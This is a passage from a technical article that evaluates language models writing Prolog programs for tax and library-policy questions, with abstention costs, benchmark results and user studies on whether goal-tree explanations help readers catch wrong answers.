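- accuracy on all cases, c / N
- accuracy on answered cases, c / (c + w)
- the share of cases answered, (c + w) / N
- the average cost, which is the total cost of the wrong answers plus a times the cost of one abstention, all divided by N.

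In an invented example, a plain chatbot gets 80 of 100 library loan questions right and 20 wrong. With an engine, it gets 60 right and 5 wrong, and refers the other 35 to a librarian. Accuracy on all questions falls from 80% to 60%, but accuracy on answered questions rises from 80% to 92%. If a referral costs €2 of staff time and a wrong answer costs €10, the total cost falls from €200 to €120. If a wrong answer costs only €4, the total rises from €80 to €90. In this example, the engine lowers the total cost when a wrong answer costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a referral.

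Accuracy on answered cases means little without the share of cases answered, because a system that answers only the easiest question can score 100%.

The evaluation should also compare the Prolog engine with the simplest way of letting a model abstain, which is to ask it twice and accept the answer only if both attempts agree. If asking twice works as well, the improvement comes from declining hard questions rather than from logic.

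### A hundred tax cases

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme made most of these comparisons in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2026). They used 100 invented cases from SARA, a dataset built around nine sections of the US federal tax code. SARA's makers edited those sections to be self-contained and unambiguous. Each case describes a person's circumstances in a few sentences, followed by a question about how much tax they owe. An answer counts as right only if it matches the correct amount to the nearest dollar.

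In the direct condition, the model reads the statutes and the case and calculates the tax itself. In the Prolog condition, it reads the same text and writes a program containing the rules and facts it needs, which SWI-Prolog then runs. If the program doesn't return an amount within 10 seconds, the system abstains.

An abstention costs $270, the average amount that Americans spend on filing their taxes according to the US tax authority, the IRS. The cost of an answer ŷ when the correct tax is y depends on the direction of the error:

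- If ŷ is too high, the cost is the overpayment, ŷ − y.
- If ŷ is too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of y, the cost is 20% of the shortfall, which is the legal penalty for a substantial understatement.
- Otherwise the cost is zero.

For someone who owes $20,000, an answer of $21,000 costs $1,000 and an answer of $14,000 costs $1,200. An answer of $16,000 costs nothing under the formula, which understates the cost of that error because it ignores interest and the trouble of correcting a return. Jurayj and colleagues call the average cost over all 100 cases the break-even price. A company that paid for every mistake would have to charge at least this much to avoid a loss, not counting the cost of running the model, which was under a dollar per question.

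These are the results for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both from 2025. The margins on the costs are 90% intervals.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy on answered cases | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | 56% | $6,432 ± 2,638 |
| o3, Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 | 83% | $47 ± 22 |
| o3, two direct answers agree | 41 | 17 | 42 | 71% | $3,472 ± 1,859 |
| o3, two Prolog answers agree | 65 | 9 | 26 | 88% | $78 ± 22 |
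| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76% | $299 ± 288 |
| GPT-5, Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 | 80% | $123 ± 29 |
| GPT-5, two direct answers agree | 73 | 9 | 18 | 89% | $219 ± 270 |
| GPT-5, two Prolog answers agree | 31 | 5 | 64 | 86% | $180 ± 23 |

For o3, Prolog produced more right answers and fewer wrong ones than direct calculation, and it did much better than asking twice. For GPT-5, Prolog removed 11 wrong answers but lost 23 right ones, while asking twice removed 15 wrong answers and lost only three right ones. With so few cases, the difference between 80% and 89% accuracy on answered cases could be due to chance, but the difference in how many people got a correct answer is large.

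Prolog also looks better for GPT-5 when judged by cost, at $123 against $219 for two agreeing direct answers, but the comparison isn't reliable because a few large mistakes, perhaps only one, decide it. With Prolog, the 34 abstentions cost $9,180 in total and the 13 wrong answers about $3,090, or $238 each. With two agreeing direct answers, the 18 abstentions cost $4,860 and the nine wrong answers about $17,000, or nearly $1,900 each. The influence of so few mistakes is also why the interval is wider than the cost itself.

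A system that always answers "$0" costs $16,227 per case under this formula. Since the penalty is 20%, the average tax due must be at least $81,000, so some households in SARA must be very rich. One overstatement for such a household can outweigh everything else in the average, so a developer should also look at the largest errors one by one.

Of the nine models in the study, only o3 got more cases right by writing Prolog than by answering directly. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 74 right answers to 38. Llama 3.3's programs gave one right answer and 43 wrong ones, at an average cost of about $252,000 per case, compared with $1,066 for its direct answers. A reasoning model built on Llama achieved its lowest cost, $266, with two right answers, one wrong one and 97 abstentions, which is slightly less than the $270 cost of never answering.

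A program that failed to run counted as an abstention, so all the wrong Prolog answers came from programs that ran successfully. SWI-Prolog proved each of o3's 15 wrong amounts from the program o3 had written, and a developer could have shown a valid goal tree for each one.

#### Why programs that run are wrong

*DeonticBench* breaks down such mistakes by comparing correct programs with those that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 wrote for hard cases they got wrong on every attempt. When the models wrote programs for the tax amounts without worked examples, 52% of the errors were wrong facts, such as the wrong filing status, 35% were wrong rules, and 13% were mistakes in arithmetic or thresholds. In questions about housing law, more than 90% of the errors were wrong rules. Taxpayers who read a goal tree might well notice a wrong filing status, because they know their own, but tenants are much less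 likely to notice that the tree uses the wrong subsection of a housing statute.

Whether Prolog helped also depended on the model. On 35 hard tax calculations, GPT-5.1 went from 15.9% right with direct answers to 44.0% with Prolog, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 41.2% to 21.9%. The contract study had a similar split. With so few cases the exact figures are uncertain, but a developer can't assume that a gain for one model will carry over to another.

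### How far asking twice goes

Asking twice catches mistakes that vary between attempts, but models often repeat their mistakes. GPT-5's two direct answers were both right in 73 of the 100 cases and gave the same wrong amount in nine. If the answers were independent, each with a 76% chance of being right, both would be right in about 58 cases and both wrong in about six. This consistency helps coverage, because few right answers are discarded, but the repeated mistakes go undetected.

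Comparing a direct answer with a Prolog answer should catch more errors than comparing two direct answers, because the two methods are less likely to go wrong in the same way. For GPT-5, this comparison gave 46 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 48 abstentions. Accuracy on answered cases was 88%, no better than with two direct answers, and far fewer cases were answered.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, found a kind of error that repeating the question usually doesn't reveal. They made 108 contradictory versions of 91 SARA cases, for example by stating that a couple files both jointly and separately. A model should decline to answer these. Of the six models they tested, the four that did best on ordinary cases instead gave the original case's answer for 63% to 76% of the contradictory ones. Asking the same question three times and checking for disagreement flagged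 only 11% to 35% of the contradictions.

Asking the same model a different question worked much better. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked only whether the facts were consistent, not what the tax was, these models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Abstaining when a model flagged a contradiction lowered accuracy on ordinary cases by at most about five percentage points. They ran most of the models at a setting that makes the output nearly repeatable, so asking for the tax twice might work better with more varied answers. Even so, paying for an extra call to check the input seems better than paying for a second calculation.

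A Prolog engine wouldn't notice these contradictions either. Definite clauses can't contradict each other, so a program that lists Alice under both filing statuses loads without complaint, and the answer may depend on which rule comes first. The developer has to add a rule that looks for the conflict, and run it before the real query:

```
conflict(P, Year) :- files_jointly(P, Year), files_separately(P, Year).
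```

### When experts write the rules

In another part of the tax study, Jurayj and colleagues gave the engine the Prolog version of the statutes that SARA's makers had written by hand, so the model translated only the facts of each case. The model was also shown five similar cases with their human-written translations. A smaller model, o4-mini, picked these from the other 99 cases.

Given the rules and examples, GPT-5 got 86 cases right and 9 wrong and abstained on 5, compared with 53, 13 and 34 when it wrote the rules itself. GPT-4.1, an older model without extended reasoning, rose from 39 right answers to 87. Both models gained much more than they did from the engine alone. The study introduced the rules and examples together, so it can't separate their effects. A developer would need both a complete translation of the law and translated cases that resemble the new ones.

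The cost for GPT-5 fell to $15.78 per case. The paper's discussion attributes this figure to a system that requires two matching answers, but its results table lists it for a single GPT-5 run and lists the matching pair at $29.28. The difference comes from the abstentions. In the single run, five abstentions cost $1,350 and nine wrong answers cost $228 in total. With two matching answers, there were ten abstentions and six wrong answers, and the wrong answers still cost $228. Requiring a match therefore added five costly abstentions and apparently removed three errors that had cost nothing under the formula.

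The second run was well worth doing for GPT-4.1. It removed three wrong answers that had cost about $23,000 in total, and the average cost fell from $248 to $40.

One combination, in which GPT-4.1 answered only if its direct calculation matched the result from the expert rules, got 47 cases right and none wrong, and abstained on 53. Its true error rate could still be about 6%, since a system with that rate would get through 47 cases without a mistake roughly one time in 20.

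#### Newer models and changed rules

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 12 models, including some newer ones, with the expert rules in every Prolog run. All 12 did better on tax amounts with Prolog. GPT-5.2 rose from 72.9% to 87.5% and Gemini 3 Pro from 81.3% to 87.5%, but GPT-5.1 gained only one point. The weakest models gained the most, with GPT-4o rising from 10.4% to 82.3%.

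SARA also contains yes/no questions, such as whether a section applies to someone. All 12 models did worse on these with Prolog, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 94.9% to 86.8%. Many of these questions need little calculation, so the engine prevents few mistakes, while translation errors can still make answers wrong. Prolog may also make a library chatbot less reliable if it mostly answers "May I borrow?" under a short policy.

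SARA has been public since 2020, and models may have seen the answers in training. To test this, Kordjamshidi and colleagues had the models pick the original wording of a case from several close paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 90% and GPT-4o between 25% and 29%. So part of the newer models' success with direct answers could come from memory.

They then changed the numbers in the statutes, in the cases, or in both, and recalculated the answers. When both were changed, GPT-5.2's direct accuracy on tax amounts fell from 73% to 62%, while its accuracy with Prolog fell only from 88% to 85%. But Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell about as much with Prolog (seven points) as without it (eight), and o4-mini's accuracy with Prolog fell from 85% to 70%.

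The comparison also favours Prolog slightly. The researchers obtained the new answers by running the expert program, which the Prolog condition also uses. If the program departs from the statutes anywhere, the direct answers lose marks for following the statutes, while the Prolog answers don't lose marks for following the program.

### Tax returns with models of late 2026

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, and the strongest ones might no longer need a program. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested this on complete US tax returns with GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The models translated the official forms and instructions once, into more than 10,000 lines of code that calculate every line of a return, instead of writing a new program for each taxpayer. The code is in Lean, which also works as an ordinary programming language. Accountants wrote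 the test returns, and a return counted as correct only if every line was correct.

| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| Direct answer with web search | 66% | 64% | 48% |
| Program written in one pass | 95% | 52.5% | 55% |
| Program after the better of two repair methods | 100% | 95% | 92.5% |

Most of GPT-6's improvement in accuracy came just from writing a program, while most of the Claude models' came from repairing theirs. To make repairs, the models ran the program on other returns, compared the results with the known values and rewrote the code. People had prepared those returns, so the repaired programs benefit from human expertise even though no expert wrote the rules. Judging by the percentages, the direct answers seem to cover 50 returns and the programs only 40. This makes the comparison approximate, but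 the accuracy gap is too large for the different number of returns to explain it.

A shared program also changes the pattern of mistakes. On returns for the previous tax year, GPT-5.5 mistranslated line 35a, which calculates the refund, and so got every return with a refund wrong. A model that calculates each return separately would probably have made more scattered mistakes. But somebody who finds the fault in the program can correct all those returns at once.

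Even a score of 100% leaves some rules untested. The test returns covered only about 73% of the program's branches, the alternative paths it can take for different taxpayers. Han and colleagues also checked 50 of the lines programmed by Claude Opus 5.5 against a reference version. They proved 43 equivalent and found cases where the other seven gave different results. Claude was wrong on six of those seven, and the reference version was wrong on the other, where it gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

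The experiment shows that turning written rules into code can still improve the answers of very strong models, at least for calculations as long as a tax return, where some lines depend on chains of up to 30 steps. However, these programs don't do backward chaining, and the experiment didn't include goal trees.

### Puzzles with an unusual "not"

*PrologMCP* reports two tests on artificial puzzles, which contain rules like "Strong people are quiet" and take two to five steps to solve. In the first test, on 400 puzzles, the Prolog route got 100% with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 translating the puzzles into Prolog. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended reasoning also got 100%, and o4-mini got 99.8%, so there was almost no room for Prolog to improve on the reasoning models. GPT-4.1 answering in one word got only 76.2%, but switching to o4-mini would have closed nearly all of that gap without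 Prolog. The Prolog route took 4.2 seconds per puzzle, compared with 11.3 for o4-mini.

The other test used 200 puzzles in which "not" has an unusual meaning. Inside a rule, it refers only to the facts stated at the beginning. Suppose Anne is sad, all sad people are rough, and anyone who is not rough is smart. The stated facts don't include that Anne is rough, so she counts as not rough, and therefore as smart. Ordinary Prolog derives that Anne is rough, so it doesn't conclude that she is smart. In all 200 puzzles, the ordinary reading would give a different answer or send Prolog into an endless loop.

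Here the reasoning models fell to 95% (Claude) and 94% (o4-mini), while the Prolog route stayed at 100% with Claude as translator and 99% with GPT-4.1. The result fits a plausible story, in which models slip back into the usual meaning of "not" and an engine doesn't. But the prompts differed in an important way. The reasoning models got an explanation of the unusual meaning, while the translating models got a recipe for encoding it. They had to write every starting fact a second time, as in `initially(sad, anne)`, and turn every "not rough" in a rule into a check of that list:

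```
smart(X) :- \+ initially(rough, X).
```

The researchers had therefore solved the difficult part before the translation began. A developer with an unusual policy could do the same. This is an advantage of Prolog, but the understanding preserved in the program is the developer's.

The correct answer to all 200 puzzles is "false", so a system that always answered "false" would have scored 100%. The Prolog route answers "false" whenever its query fails, and a query can fail because the model left out a rule, so some faulty translations could have been marked correct. A set with equal numbers of true and false answers would have ruled this out.

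The server described in *PrologMCP* can return a proof tree, but the tree contributed little to these results. Every program loaded on the first attempt, so the tests thoroughly exercised only the functions for loading a program and running a query.

### Asking for missing facts

Sometimes a system should let the user supply missing information instead of answering or giving up. Gann and Gertz built their system around this idea. Its engine records which Prolog module each rule comes from, so a trace can link its steps to passages. The system can also reuse the modules for later questions.

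For each module, the language model also writes rules without arguments, such as `can_not_get_winter_fuel_payment`, which stand for complete yes/no claims. The system ranks these claims by their similarity to the user's question and has the model build the query from the best matches only. This avoids the mismatched names that probably caused ProSLM's mistake about the dining hall.

Facts about the user have no value at first. When the engine reaches one, the system asks the user about it. If the user doesn't know, the system runs the query once with the fact true and once with it false. It gives an answer if both runs agree, and otherwise reports that it needs more information. Suppose Cara doesn't know whether she has an overdue book. If she isn't a library member, the answer to her query is no either way. If she is a member, the answer depends on whether she has an overdue book, so the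 system reports that it needs that information.

Gann and Gertz tested this on 8,276 ShARC questions, with a language model playing the user. For each question, the system had to answer yes or no, ask for more information, or report that the passages were irrelevant. All these results are for systems that start without training on ShARC:

| System | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages, no Prolog | gpt-oss-20b | 42.8% |
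| Retrieved passages, no Prolog | GPT-5 mini | 53.7% |
| Prolog modules | gpt-oss-20b | 61.1% |
| Right passage and all user information, no Prolog | gpt-oss-20b | 64.1% |
| Right passage and all user information, no Prolog | GPT-5 mini | 69.9% |

The Prolog system outperforms ordinary retrieval with the same small model, but its lead disappears when that model is given the right passage and everything the user knows. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from finding out what information is missing. The ordinary system could also ask one round of questions, but it often rejected relevant passages before asking any, which lowered its score for a reason unrelated to logic.

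When the user's information was insufficient, the Prolog system reported this 61% of the time, compared with 19% for ordinary retrieval and 23% for the fully informed model of the same size. However, it also requested more information unnecessarily on 31% of the questions whose answer was yes.

It also still gave definite answers to almost a third of the questions with insufficient information, saying yes to 17% and no to 15%. The follow-up questions can't prevent this if the model leaves a condition out of the module, as with marriage in the allowance example.

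### Finding the cause of a gain

A developer who wants to know what an improvement comes from can build the system up one part at a time, with the same model and the same test cases:

1. The model answers every question.
2. The model may also abstain, for example when two answers disagree or when it finds a contradiction in the facts.
3. The model also gets the experts' rules, but still works out the answer itself.
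4. The engine runs those rules on facts that the model translates.
5. The user sees the goal tree.

Each step isolates one contribution: abstention, the experts' rules, the engine and the tree. The published comparisons skip some steps. Kordjamshidi and colleagues went from step 1 to step 4, so their gains combine the effects of the expert rules and the engine. The best evidence about the engine without expert rules is the tax study's main comparison, in which the model saw the same text in both conditions. With the engine, o3 got 19 more answers right and GPT-5 got 23 fewer. Asking GPT-5 twice showed that abstention alone could remove most of its wrong answers.

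The last step can't change any of these accuracy scores, because the engine produces its result before anyone sees a tree. Jurayj and colleagues rightly argue that taxpayers and auditors could inspect the program's reasoning, but none took part in the study. A developer can't learn from its results how many of GPT-5's 13 wrong programs a reader would have caught, or how many of the 53 right ones a reader would have wrongly rejected.

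## Testing whether readers judge answers better with a tree

Readers' ability to catch wrong answers like these depends on their discernment, the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Trust ratings can rise while discernment falls, so they don't show whether readers would catch wrong answers.

### Acceptance and correct decisions

A reader decides correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. With R for a right answer and A for acceptance,

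share of correct decisions = P(R) × P(A | R) + P(not R) × (1 − P(A | not R)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tree raises acceptance of right answers from 80% to 90% and acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 60%. The effect on decisions depends on how often the system is wrong:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Correct decisions without the tree | Correct decisions with the tree |
|---|---|---|
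| A quarter | 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 75% | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 77.5% |
| Half | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65% |

Readers behave the same way in both rows. With the tree, their decisions are correct 10 points more often on right answers and 20 points less often on wrong ones, so the tree improves overall accuracy only if right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one. Discernment falls from 40 points to 30 in both rows. The small gain in the first row comes from readers accepting more answers from a system that is usually right. A reader who accepted every answer there would make the correct decision 75% of the time.

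For every 100 answers in the first row, the tree prevents 7.5 wrongful rejections but causes 5 wrongful acceptances. Despite the net gain, the library would be better off without the tree if accepting a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. An experiment should therefore report separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Researchers call accepting wrong answers overreliance and rejecting right ones underreliance.

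### Auditors and an expert system

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested three kinds of explanation on 20 practising auditors. A simulated expert system audited an invented medical products company and reached six conclusions. The auditors rated their belief in each conclusion before and after reading an explanation. A trace listed the system's steps, a justification gave the reasons behind them, and a strategy explanation described the system's overall plan. For Ben's suspension, the trace would be his goal tree. The justification would add the reason for the 30-day limit, which is to let other readers get the books, and the strategy explanation would describe how the program checks membership before it looks for a suspension.

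The explanations increased the auditors' belief in the conclusions, and justifications increased it most. This fits Clancey's objection that a trace leaves out the reasons for the rules. But more belief is an improvement only if the conclusions are right, and the ratings measured how much belief changed, not whether the auditors could tell a sound conclusion from a faulty one. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to hold in other fields where decisions are hard to verify, but those are also the fields where it is hardest to notice that an explanation has persuaded people of something false.

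The auditors could choose which kind of explanation to see for each conclusion, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019). Some of the difference between the three kinds of explanation may therefore come from which conclusions the auditors wanted justified.

### Explanations that were always true

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, measured performance as well as trust. They had 213 people adjust a simulated egg cooker. An AI system recommended values for six parameters, such as the egg's mass and starting temperature, and some were wrong. Participants had five tries to correct them and produce a soft-boiled egg. Everyone cooked three eggs with only the recommended values, then three more with an explanation that named the parameters to change and gave a range for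 each. A third got it as a bar chart, a third as rules and a third as sentences.

People succeeded with 54% of the eggs when they had an explanation and 29% when they didn't. Trust rose with every format, and the formats didn't differ significantly in trust or success. The rise in trust was small, with the average total score going from 58.6 to 61.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The eggs without explanations always came first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The explanations also narrowed down the solution, which a goal tree for a wrong answer wouldn't do. Most importantly, every explanation was true, so although Chakraborty and colleagues report no evidence of overreliance, their participants never had a false explanation to reject.

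### When checking is worth the effort

Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suggest that this was because checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. On their account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and an explanation helps if it makes checking much easier.

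The experiment testing this used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path as a highlighted line, which ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the line made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance, presumably because following a line is far easier than solving a maze of that size.

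The form of the explanation also affected overreliance. When the AI gave its path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted line, and about as many as with no explanation. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. In another of the studies, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

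For a goal tree, a rough version of the calculation is that reading is worthwhile if

P(answer is wrong) × P(reading reveals the mistake) × loss from the mistake > cost of reading.

Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, readers who check the tree catch half of the mistakes, and each mistake wastes an hour of the reader's time. Then checking the tree saves at most three minutes per answer on average, so it is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. The tree for Ben's suspension takes a few seconds to read, and Ben knows whether he still has the book. A tree with 40 nodes like `status(pool, 1100, monday, [p_weather])` could easily take more than three minutes, and most readers wouldn't recognise a mistake in it, so they would do better to telephone the pool. Plain wording and collapsed intermediate steps make a tree quicker to read, and familiar facts at the leaves make readers more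 likely to notice a mistake.

Wrong suggestions were easier to spot in the mazes than wrong answers would be in most goal trees, because each wrong suggestion came with a path that visibly went through a wall. The tree for a wrong answer usually contains no invalid step, so the reader usually has to recognize that a leaf is false. If Ben returned his book last week, he will object to the leaf "Ben has a book 45 days overdue", but a librarian who has just started work has no reason to.

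### Trees and text

Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, in *In the Head of the Beholder*, ran four user studies of proofs in a logic used for formal vocabularies, such as medical terminologies. In the first, 16 students rated short proofs as easier than long ones, whether the proofs were shown as trees or text. In a later online study, 173 people tended to rank trees as easier to understand than text, but they answered questions about the proofs no better with trees. The average score was 2.36 out of 12, so the questions were too hard to show whether trees help people understand proofs.

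The later study used sentences like "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes", so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Alrabbaa and colleagues had stopped using real subjects because some of the students immediately spotted a counterintuitive premise without looking at the proof. This interfered with a study of proof formats, but a goal tree should make it possible for readers to spot such premises. The students' behaviour suggests that a developer will gain more from using leaves that readers can recognise than from improving the layout.

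*STL* (2023), a study of people checking formal logic, also found no significant difference in performance between formulas, text and trees. Participants tended to prefer text and disagreed most about trees, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest.

### Finding mistakes in a language model's steps

Recent experiments on language models come closer to a chatbot user's situation. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 125 students checked worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Some read ordinary text. Others used an interactive version with highlighted steps, lines of simplified code, or a graph that looks much like a goal tree, with arrows connecting the quantities.

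Students with the graph judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for those with ordinary text. However, each student saw nine wrong solutions and one right one, so someone who rejected all ten would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. Students with the graph also identified the faulty step more often (85.2% against 66.1%), which is more convincing because they couldn't have done that just by rejecting every solution. Students with the other two interactive versions did almost as well as those with the graph, and all three versions had extra features such as a summary of the problem and colour-coded quantities, so the graph's arrows may have contributed little.

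Many of the planted mistakes, such as calculation errors, could not occur in an engine's proof. Results for a goal tree would depend on the mistakes that could, such as a wrong number copied from the problem.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used equal numbers of right and wrong answers and measured acceptance of each. They recruited 125 high school graduates and gave them problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1 and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The table shows how often each group of 25 accepted the answers:

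| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the full reasoning helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones as much as the arguments for and against did. It raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped. Which is better depends on the system's error rate. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people accepted answers at the same rates as in the study, they would decide correctly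 72% of the time with the full reasoning and 66% with the arguments for and against. If most answers were wrong, the arguments for and against would be better.

All these differences could be due to chance. With 25 people per group, each judging four right and four wrong answers, an experiment can reliably detect a difference in discernment between two groups only if it is nearly 30 points or larger.

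The participants' ratings show how questionnaires can mislead. Participants said the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time when they saw a one-sided argument, and 56.5% of the time when they saw the full reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments after seeing the answers, so they couldn't describe how DeepSeek-R1 had reached them. People also accepted more wrong answers with the one-sided arguments than in any other condition.

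A goal tree is a one-sided argument too, because it contains only support for the answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gives another reason to include the case against the answer. In an exploratory analysis, when a model's guess was wrong, people who had seen arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than people who had seen none. A library could print "This answer is wrong if Ana has an overdue book that nobody recorded" beside Ana's tree. The developer can write such a sentence once for each negated condition, without asking a language model to argue against the answer.

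### An experiment with goal trees

No published experiment seems to have shown readers goal trees from a logic engine for both right and wrong answers. The nearest recent work on formal proofs, *Explorable Proofs* (2026), compares a written proof and a chatbot with proofs that readers can explore step by step, but it tests how well people understand a proof, not whether they notice a wrong answer. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) leaves a similar question open for database queries written by a model, and proposes deliberately including queries that run normally but return the wrong result, a method that would also work for goal trees.

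For the library's chatbot, the researchers would plant mistakes that leave every step of the tree valid:

| Mistake | Example | What the reader sees in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | Ben returned his book last week | "Ben has a book 45 days overdue" |
| Missing record | Nobody recorded Ana's overdue book | "No overdue record for Ana" |
| Missing exception | Ben is housebound, and the policy exempts housebound readers | The 30-day rule without the exception |
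| Wrong query | Ben asked about reserving a book | A proof about borrowing |

Participants need to know what real readers would know in order to recognise a false leaf. Each would get a short description of their own loans and could open the lending policy, which takes time to read. They would then accept or reject the chatbot's answers and earn a bonus for every correct decision.

Four randomly assigned groups would see the same responses with different additions:

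- nothing else
- an explanation written by the language model
- the leaves of the goal tree, without the steps between them
- the full goal tree, in template English.

Comparing readers who see only the leaves with readers who see the full tree would show whether the steps help them judge answers, a question that Alrabbaa and colleagues also raise. The responses should be worded identically in all four groups, since a confident tone could affect whether readers accept them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varies tone and correctness separately for this reason.

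If each person judges ten right and ten wrong answers, about 80 people per group would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in discernment four times out of five, assuming people don't differ too much. Equal numbers of right and wrong answers give the most precise measurement, but people may become suspicious if half the answers are wrong. A second run should therefore use the chatbot's real error rate, and the library should base its decision on the share of answers people judge correctly in that run.

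The researchers should also record how long people take and which node they object to. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) includes another useful measure, the share of wrong answers that user feedback corrects. A tree might help with this even if it doesn't improve discernment, because it can help users give specific feedback, such as "I returned that book on Tuesday", instead of just "That's wrong".

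The study should report results separately for each type of mistake, because an average could hide opposite effects. The tree will probably help people notice wrong records about themselves, and it may help them notice wrong queries if they read the root carefully. It probably won't help much with missing exceptions unless they open the policy. It could do harm when a record is missing, if "No overdue record for Ana" reassures a librarian who would otherwise have checked the shelf. In that case, the library could keep the trees for refusals, where Ben can dispute the record, and have staff check the shelf before relying on a tree like Ana's.
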